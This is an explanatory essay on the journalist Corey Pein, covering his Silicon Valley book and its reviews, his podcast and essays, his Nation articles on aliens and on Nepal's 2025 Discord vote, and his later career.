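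Pein's own company was called Laborize. The Publishers Weekly review of *Live Work Work Work Die* describes it as an app for organising unions, but misses the joke that its customers were to be employers. Unions usually win their members better pay and benefits, which raise a company's costs, so a business could hurt a competitor by secretly funding a union drive among its workers. Pein got the idea from Uber, which had used what he called "stealthy labor-organizing-style tactics" to lure drivers away from Lyft. He wondered why Lyft shouldn't retaliate by unionising Uber.

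According to Truthdig, Laborize got a few laughs, one serious warning and no money. Truthdig calls the scheme illegal, while Brady calls it "ambiguously legal". It works very well as satire, because an investor who sees at once why a union would damage Uber has conceded that Uber's advantage depends partly on not having one. But it doesn't show whether outsiders can raise money, since sensible investors would have refused the same pitch from a Stanford graduate.

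Pein has better evidence that the odds were poor for people without connections. A Silicon Valley veteran took him aside and expressed pity for the newcomers who "still believed the hype about meritocracy", in a passage that e-flux's *Live Work Work Work Die* reproduces from Clark's review. Tribune retells the story of Adrian, a developer whose startup failed and who later attempted suicide while deep in debt. Pein wrote that people like Adrian "were only doing what they were told", because the Obama administration had promoted coding as a route to a job. He also copied out posts from Hacker News, a forum popular with founders, asking how to pay off a failed company's debts or what to do about imminent homelessness. People in trouble are more likely to post such questions, so the posts don't show how common the trouble was, but they do show that failure could leave someone with no savings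 in debt or facing homelessness.

Reviewers often repeat Pein's most striking number, a 95 percent failure rate, and some get it wrong. The New Republic traces it to a 2012 Harvard Business School study of venture-backed startups. Kirkus Reviews applies it to entrepreneurs in general, and Truthdig counts Pein among the 95 percent, though he never raised any money. The number also depends on what counts as failure, because a company can miss its investors' targets and still pay its staff. Venture capitalists allow for a high failure rate, so it isn't a sign of a swindle. It matters more who bears the loss, since a fund can spread it over dozens of companies and Adrian had only one.

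### Who pays

Pein argues in the book that many startups have almost nothing behind them and live on investors' hopes. Tribune cites Clinkle, a payments app that raised $25 million although its users could pay only other Clinkle users. The most serious case is Theranos, whose founder Elizabeth Holmes raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a blood-testing machine that didn't work. Pein attributed her success with investors to university connections and clever branding, which included dressing like Steve Jobs. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

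Google, Facebook and Amazon made large profits, so they were not empty in this way. Pein needed a different argument for the giants, and he took it from a union official. He told Dundas and Patail that these companies make their users or workers bear costs that a business would normally pay itself. Uber, the clearest example, avoided the minimum wage, payroll taxes and health insurance by treating its drivers as independent contractors, who had to cover the difference or go without. Facebook, by his account, sells advertising alongside material that its users write for free.

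The argument is strong for Uber and much weaker for Facebook. An Uber driver who pays for a car and has no insurance bears a cost that an employer would normally share. A Facebook user gets a free service in return and may think the trade is fair. Pein went too far when he said that users and workers create the companies' value and "don't get a piece of it". In the same interview he mentioned entry-level salaries of $200,000 a year, so some workers were evidently getting a large piece. He would have done better to say that the industry splits its workforce into a well-paid core and many contractors who serve it. He illustrated this split vividly when he said that the most common job on the errand service TaskRabbit was standing in line at restaurants for somebody else.

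He also wanted to explain why decent people put up with the arrangement. His answer, which Kirkus quotes, was that most people in the industry thought their work was moral "because it increased consumer choice and therefore freedom". The lucky newcomers he met spoke as though their displaced neighbours had chosen poverty, just as they themselves had chosen to learn to code. Pein called this outlook "cutthroat libertarianism" and said even many self-described liberals shared it. He found the happiest people in dull engineering jobs at old companies, where they clocked in and out much as car workers once had.

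Dundas and Patail summarise Pein's conclusion as a demand that the public take back the internet, which government agencies created and private companies captured. He suggested pressing members of Congress on data protection, hate speech and gig work, picketing Facebook and Google if that failed, and developing network protocols that stay under public control. The protocol proposal would need much more detail before anyone could judge it.

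### Stanford, the far right and the Singularity

In the last third of the book, Pein moves on from his own story. He starts with Stanford University, whose founder, Leland Stanford, had mistreated immigrant railway workers. Its founding president, David Starr Jordan, wrote a pamphlet on eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children, and told the class of 1907 that "an aristocracy of brains is the final purpose of democracy". According to Truthdig, Pein connects this past to the hate groups on today's internet platforms. The connection is too remote, because eugenics was respectable at many American universities in Jordan's day and so can't explain what later set Stanford or its neighbours apart.

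Pein is more convincing when he reports what people said to him. He told Dundas and Patail that he kept hearing about racial differences, including the claim that Chinese people are smarter because of their genes, and he compared this to how railway barons once talked about their labourers. Salon says the book then connects the industry's utopian hopes to the "tech fascist" movement he described in his 2014 essay. But he overstated the industry's part in the wider far right when he said in the interview that American cities wouldn't have "burning swastikas and torchlight rallies" without Google, Facebook and Twitter. The Ku Klux Klan marched through Washington in 1925, and American Nazis filled Madison Square Garden in 1939. Social media may well have made such rallies easier to organise.

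This part of the book also covers the Singularity, the predicted point when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Kirkus reports that Pein attended conferences promoting the idea and found a "near-religious faith in technology". Truthdig says he covers Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the Singularity, and the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that began by advocating nanotechnology. Neither review reports any argument from Pein about whether or when machines will overtake people. Comparing the belief to religion doesn't settle that question, since people can also be fervent about things that are true.

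These reviews also don't mention Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, or the rationalist community, the writers and programmers around him who are concerned with reasoning and AI risk. It is unclear whether the book discusses them. Leaving them out would matter, because people who fear the Singularity want very different things from people who look forward to it.

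In *Everybody Freeze!*, an essay for *The Baffler*, Pein (2016) attacked a front-page *New York Times* feature about Kim Suozzi, who died of brain cancer at 23. She had chosen cryonic preservation, in which a company freezes a dead person's body or head in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Pein called the procedure "ritualistic corpse mutilation" and its practitioners scam artists. He had good reason to want more scepticism from the *Times*, since nobody has revived a frozen human being. But a scam requires sellers who know that the product doesn't work, and many advocates of cryonics have signed up to be frozen themselves. Pein may also have written a report for *The Baffler* from a Singularity conference in Amsterdam, but this is unconfirmed.

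Pein made no forecast about AI in the 2018 interview, but he claimed that someone at MIT had built a headset that "can read your mind" and pick up a sentence as the wearer thinks it. He was probably referring to AlterEgo, which detects faint muscle signals in the face and jaw when the wearer silently forms words, so it can't pick up thoughts that don't produce those signals. Researchers have since decoded some imagined speech, but they used electrodes implanted in the brains of paralysed volunteers.

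He was also careless about the DNA-testing company 23andMe. He called it "Google's 23andMe" and asked whether its customers were handing Google their genetic code, but Google had invested in the company and didn't own it. His worry about where the data might end up was still reasonable, since 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 with its customers' genetic records among its assets.

### What reviewers made of it

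Most reviewers liked the book, usually for its comedy and its view of the industry from below. Salon compared it to Hunter S. Thompson's *Hell's Angels*, and Kirkus praised Pein for finding out how Silicon Valley works without getting distracted by its "shiny objects". Some of this praise came from people who already agreed with him. Salon's reviewer, Keith Spencer, said he shared Pein's left-wing politics and had watched the boom drive out family and friends, and Jacobin is a socialist magazine. Such reviews may be right, but they are a poor test of whether the book could persuade a sceptic.

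Saval is the most useful critic because he shared much of Pein's hostility to the industry and still thought the book fell short. He complained of an "aura of laziness". When Pein visited Google's headquarters, he never got inside a building, though Saval says that getting in is not hard. Pein wandered around outside and wrote that the real story lay behind the blackened windows. Saval objected that others had already reported this story, about data mining and the like, in work Pein didn't cite.

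The complaint about citations is the more damaging one. Pein doesn't need footnotes for what he saw himself, such as the toilet paper at Excelsior House. But much of the last third concerns events he did not witness and people he did not interview, and a reader who doubts those pages needs to know where they came from. His failure to get into Google matters less, because a tour of the offices would probably have added only another description of free food, and he had found a subject that reporters with better access tended to miss. Saval partly concedes this when he writes that the book captures "something essential about Silicon Valley that has eluded other authors", because Pein starts at the bottom of the industry and never gets out.

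Saval also called the book "exhausting" and "one-note". The *Daily Mail* disagreed, saying that Pein knew when to present the material without comment. Pein does drop the jokes when telling Adrian's story, as *Tribune* points out, and the story is better for it. Macmillan's *Live Work Work Work Die* page quotes the *Daily Mail* passage and Saval's compliment about "something essential", but leaves out all of Saval's criticism.

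Critics disagreed about which part of the book was stronger. Truthdig found the stories of failed founders depressingly alike and preferred the later chapters on corruption, though it thought the change of direction abrupt. Clark found Laborize funny and the last third frightening. Pein's choice of targets is most open to question in the later chapters. The Booklist review, excerpted on Book Marks, praises the book but describes the extremists in it as a "small but vocal faction". Its reviewer took from Pein that they met little resistance from the rest of the industry. If so, they deserved attention despite their small number, but a lack of open opposition doesn't show that the industry supported them, and most of the people Pein lived with seem to have been too busy working to get much involved with either side.

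## What has he done since the book?

When the book came out in April 2018, Pein was writing a column for *The Baffler* and hosting a podcast, "News from Nowhere", that the magazine also carried. He seems to have published much less since then. His two later articles for *The Nation* are about visiting aliens and an uprising in Nepal. It is unconfirmed whether he has returned to local reporting in Portland.

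### "News from Nowhere"

Pein's podcast shares its name with *News from Nowhere*, William Morris's 1890 novel about a socialist England of the future. It had reached its seventeenth episode by August 30, 2017, according to The Baffler's podcast feed, so many of the episodes came out before the book. The magazine then told listeners to subscribe to Pein's own feed for future episodes. It is unclear when the show ended.

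The Baffler's *Bafflercasts* page describes episodes 12 to 17, in which Pein mostly interviewed other writers about the far right, war and political violence. In episode 15, the reporter Jason Wilson, who had attended a white nationalist conference in Nashville, discussed far-right media from Breitbart to the conspiracy site Infowars. For episode 16, "Fire and Fury", Wilson sent an account from Charlottesville, Virginia, where a white nationalist had driven a car into counter-protesters that month, killing a woman. Pein also talked to the journalist Tim Shorrock about North Korea, which Donald Trump had just threatened with "fire and fury".

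In other, more historical episodes, Adam Hochschild talked about the Spanish Civil War and Andrea Pitzer about concentration camps from Auschwitz to Guantánamo. Episode 12, "Techies and Tankies", was closest to the book. Elmo Keep discussed attempts to extend human life, and the broadcaster Michael Brooks discussed "tankies", a mocking name for leftists who defend authoritarian communist governments.

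Wilson's reports gave the show firsthand observation of the people he described. Pein's essays on neoreaction mostly lacked this, because he had worked largely from blog posts, recorded talks and leaked emails.

### "Blame the Computer"

In "Blame the Computer", a *Baffler* piece from shortly before the book, Pein criticized the academic field of computer science. The fullest summary of the piece is in *Don't blame Computer Science*, a reply by the blogger nicidob dated April 2, 2018. Pein opened with the false missile alert in Hawaii that January. He then drew on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who thought people should never hand certain decisions to machines. Pein also examined the motives of two men who had shaped the field, including Frederick Terman, who built up Stanford's ties to industry and the military. He concluded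 that computer science was a "myopic concentration of collective effort" on "gadget-enabled inquiry".

nicidob agreed with a good deal of this. Military money had built the leading departments, and MIT's annual budget rose from $3 million in 1939 to more than $115 million in 1964, mostly through defense contracts. nicidob also accepted that many new graduates cared more about using tools than understanding ideas. The success of machine learning had made this worse, because fairly simple models with enough data now beat methods that had taken years of careful study.

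But nicidob thought Pein had ignored the field's intellectual foundations. About half of computer scientists come from mathematics and study computation in the abstract, while the rest are closer to engineers and build systems that process information from the world. nicidob also argued that greedy people had gone into computing for the money, and would move to biotechnology or robotics if the money did.

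This last argument is a good one. It weakens any case that computer science made its graduates selfish, but it doesn't show that their education is adequate. A programmer at a large company can change a product that a billion people use, which is a reason to teach programmers some ethics whatever their motives for enrolling. This is compatible with nicidob's suggestion that anyone who values ethics courses should want them in every field.

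nicidob also found the section on Hawaii distracting, with some justification. The alert went out because an emergency worker mistook a drill for a real attack. Better software might have made the mistake harder to commit, but the episode says little about what universities teach.

The philosopher Samir Chopra also replied, writing in *Contra Corey Pein, Computer Science Is A Science* that technology badly needed sophisticated criticism and that Pein's piece wasn't it. He took Pein to be complaining about the lack of ethics teaching in computer science courses. That complaint doesn't depend on whether the subject counts as a science. Medical schools, for example, teach ethics without first deciding how much of medicine is science.

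### "Corporate fascist dictatorship"

In an interview that June to promote the book, Willamette Week's *Corey Pein Went to Silicon Valley to Make It Rich* (2018), Pein made the stronger claim that people in the industry wanted a state where they could "experiment on people without any interference" from any government. He called this a "corporate fascist dictatorship" and said the idea was very strong among senior managers and venture capitalists.

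"Fascist" is the wrong word here, because fascists wanted an all-powerful national state and the investors who pay for floating settlements and private cities want to escape national states. Pein was also poorly placed to say how common the idea was among senior managers, since he had spent his time near the bottom of the industry.

He was more accurate about experiments. An investment fund that Peter Thiel backed has since put money into Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras, and a company there has sold an experimental gene therapy outside the reach of American drug regulators. But the company's customers volunteered, and the zone's founders did not escape interference, because the Honduran congress voted in 2022 to repeal the law that allowed such zones.

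### Would aliens be socialist?

On December 26, 2022, *The Nation* published *Are Aliens Who Visit Earth Likely to Be Socialist?*, a debate between Pein and A.M. Gittlitz. Gittlitz had written a book about the Posadists, a communist sect from Argentina that expected flying saucers to bring help against capitalism. He argues that visiting aliens would likely be socialist, while Pein argues that nobody should assume so.

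Gittlitz argues that any species that reaches Earth must have overcome the conflicts that threaten humanity. The Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy could send a detectable signal, depends partly on how long such civilisations last. Humans have been broadcasting for only about a century and already have the means to destroy themselves, whereas a species able to reach Earth must have lasted much longer. Gittlitz finds versions of this idea in J. Posadas, the sect's leader, and in the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who wrote a book on alien life with Carl Sagan. He adds that "socialist" is the Marxist term for a society without divisions of class, nation, race and gender. He also concedes that there is no evidence of aliens, and treats most theories about them as political metaphors.

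Pein had been interested in the subject since December 2017, when the *New York Times* revealed a Pentagon programme that studied unexplained objects in the sky. He noted that the American government had not ruled out alien visitors. In March 2024 the Pentagon office that investigates such sightings reported that it had found no evidence of alien technology.

He accepted that there was "something to" the argument from survival, but denied that technology dictates politics. His examples were Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for the Nazis and then for the United States, and Elon Musk. These examples don't rebut Gittlitz's argument, which was about what a civilisation needs to last for centuries. A society can build a rocket long before it faces that test. The better reply is that socialism may not be the only way to survive that long. A dictatorship that controlled every weapon, or a well-run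 federation of market economies, might also prevent a nuclear war.

Pein mainly argued that socialism is a human concept, tied to human history and biology. That alone doesn't show that it couldn't apply to aliens, since "predator" is also a human concept and could still describe an animal on another planet. He did better when he asked what would happen to labour if the aliens had free energy, and whether they had jobs at all. Socialism is an answer to the question of who should control work and what it produces, which might never come up in a species that had neither work nor scarcity.

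He conceded that people would probably call the visitors socialist if they came in peace and proposed sharing, but said this would only be a label. He was more careful about attributing a familiar ideology to them than he had been with Thiel.

### Nepal's vote on Discord

Pein's next article for *The Nation* was much more serious. In September 2025, young Nepalis who called their movement "Gen Z" rose up against a government that had banned the main social media platforms. Crowds burned the parliament and the Supreme Court, and at least 72 people died, most of them protesters killed by police. The prime minister, KP Sharma Oli, resigned, and Sushila Karki, a former Supreme Court justice who had campaigned against corruption, took over as interim leader.

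Karki had first won a vote on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Pein (2025) recounts in *Nepal’s Revolution Wasn’t Televised, but It Was on Discord* that a Nepali organisation called Hami Nepal ran the vote in a chat room with 160,000 members while it was negotiating with the army. Karki beat four other candidates. Reason's *Nepal's Socialist Government Banned Social Media, So Activists Plotted a Revolution* puts the membership at 100,000 and describes a rushed discussion of whom to recommend to the army, rather than a true election.

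Pein thought the uprising had shown that people without power could still use technology to force change. Hami Nepal used Instagram and YouTube to send out march routes and safety advice, including a tip to wear school uniforms to look more sympathetic. Members also learned about government in the chat. One law graduate told Al Jazeera that many of them hadn't known what dissolving parliament meant and had worked it out together with help from experts.

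Most of the article concerns the limits. Pein asked who drew up the shortlist, who chose the moderators and what stopped people from voting twice. Some members wanted Balen Shah, the mayor of Kathmandu, but the moderators said they couldn't reach him, and Shah later endorsed Karki. Hami Nepal did not list its funders on its website despite a promise of transparency. Its founder, Sudan Gurung, demanded that Karki go almost as soon as she took office, because he disliked her choice of ministers.

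Pein also doubted that poor rural Nepalis, many of whom speak local languages, had as much say as urban students and Nepalis living abroad. He offered no figures on who took part, but the size of the membership supports his doubt. Even if all 160,000 members had voted, they would have made up about 0.5% of Nepal's 31 million people.

He was right that a chat room cannot replace an election. But he left out that Nepal's president had already called a general election for March 2026. Choosing a caretaker for six months requires a much smaller mandate than choosing a government for a full term, and the ordinary procedure had collapsed along with Oli's government. The lack of safeguards was still a serious fault, because whoever controlled the chat had a say in who would run the country until the election.

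The chat was closed to new members, so Pein relied on other news organisations for what happened inside it. His best first-hand material came from a visit to Kathmandu that summer. Outside the airport he watched families say tearful goodbyes to young people leaving for jobs in the Gulf states. The scene supports his view that the ban set off the uprising but that unemployment, inequality and corruption were its underlying causes. He liked inDrive, a taxi app that lets passengers and drivers agree on a price, until he realised he was haggling over what was, to him, small change, and he concluded that no app could fix that sort of inequality.

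Nepal also complicated Pein's 2018 call for the public to take back the internet. Oli's government had presented its social media bill as regulation of the platforms, but Pein thought the bill would have put them under authoritarian control. He wrote that in a better world companies like Meta wouldn't be in the middle of every online conversation, and the government wouldn't necessarily be there either, but he didn't say who would run the services instead.

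In a short passage of the article, Pein called artificial intelligence "the pinnacle of computerized managerialism", a tool for weakening workers and intellectuals and automating social control. He also said governments were handing decisions about military targets to computers "accountable to no one". He presented Nepal's chat room as a possible counterexample, in which technology had served people at the bottom.

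He gave no evidence for the claims about AI, and the contrast with Discord is weaker than he made it sound. Discord also belongs to an American company, and the protesters used it for their own purposes. Pein did not explain why people couldn't do the same with AI. He could have argued that the most capable systems cost so much to build that a few companies will always control them, but he would then have had to account for the models that anyone can download and run.

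This appears to be the only piece on technology that Pein has published since 2023, though freelance work is easy to miss. The Nation lists only one other piece by him, the debate about aliens. The Daily Beast has an author page for him with a one-line biography and no articles, so it is unclear what he wrote for it, or when.

### Back at Willamette Week?

*Willamette Week* called Pein a former staff writer in June 2018, as did Macmillan in its author biography. His undated staff page at the paper lists a work email address. He may have returned recently, but the page could equally date from his stint there in 2012.

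The same page also shows news headlines from early 2026, but at least three of the stories are by colleagues. Andrew Schwartz wrote *“Ghost” Physicians Haunt Medicaid Registries in Great Number* (2026), about doctors who enrol in the public insurance programme for people on low incomes and never see its patients. Anthony Effinger wrote *Cider Riot Attackers Must Pay $760,007 in Damages to Tasting Room’s Owner* (2026), about a right-wing attack on a Portland bar in 2019. The paper's editor, Aaron Mesh, wrote *She Took Her 13-Year-Old Daughter to a Labor March* (2026), in which a mother describes how federal immigration officers tear-gassed the crowd. A fourth story, about roughly $20 million that Portland's Housing Bureau had not spent, has no confirmed author, and its appearance on Pein's page does not show that he wrote it. No story in the paper from 2025 or 2026 is known to carry his byline.
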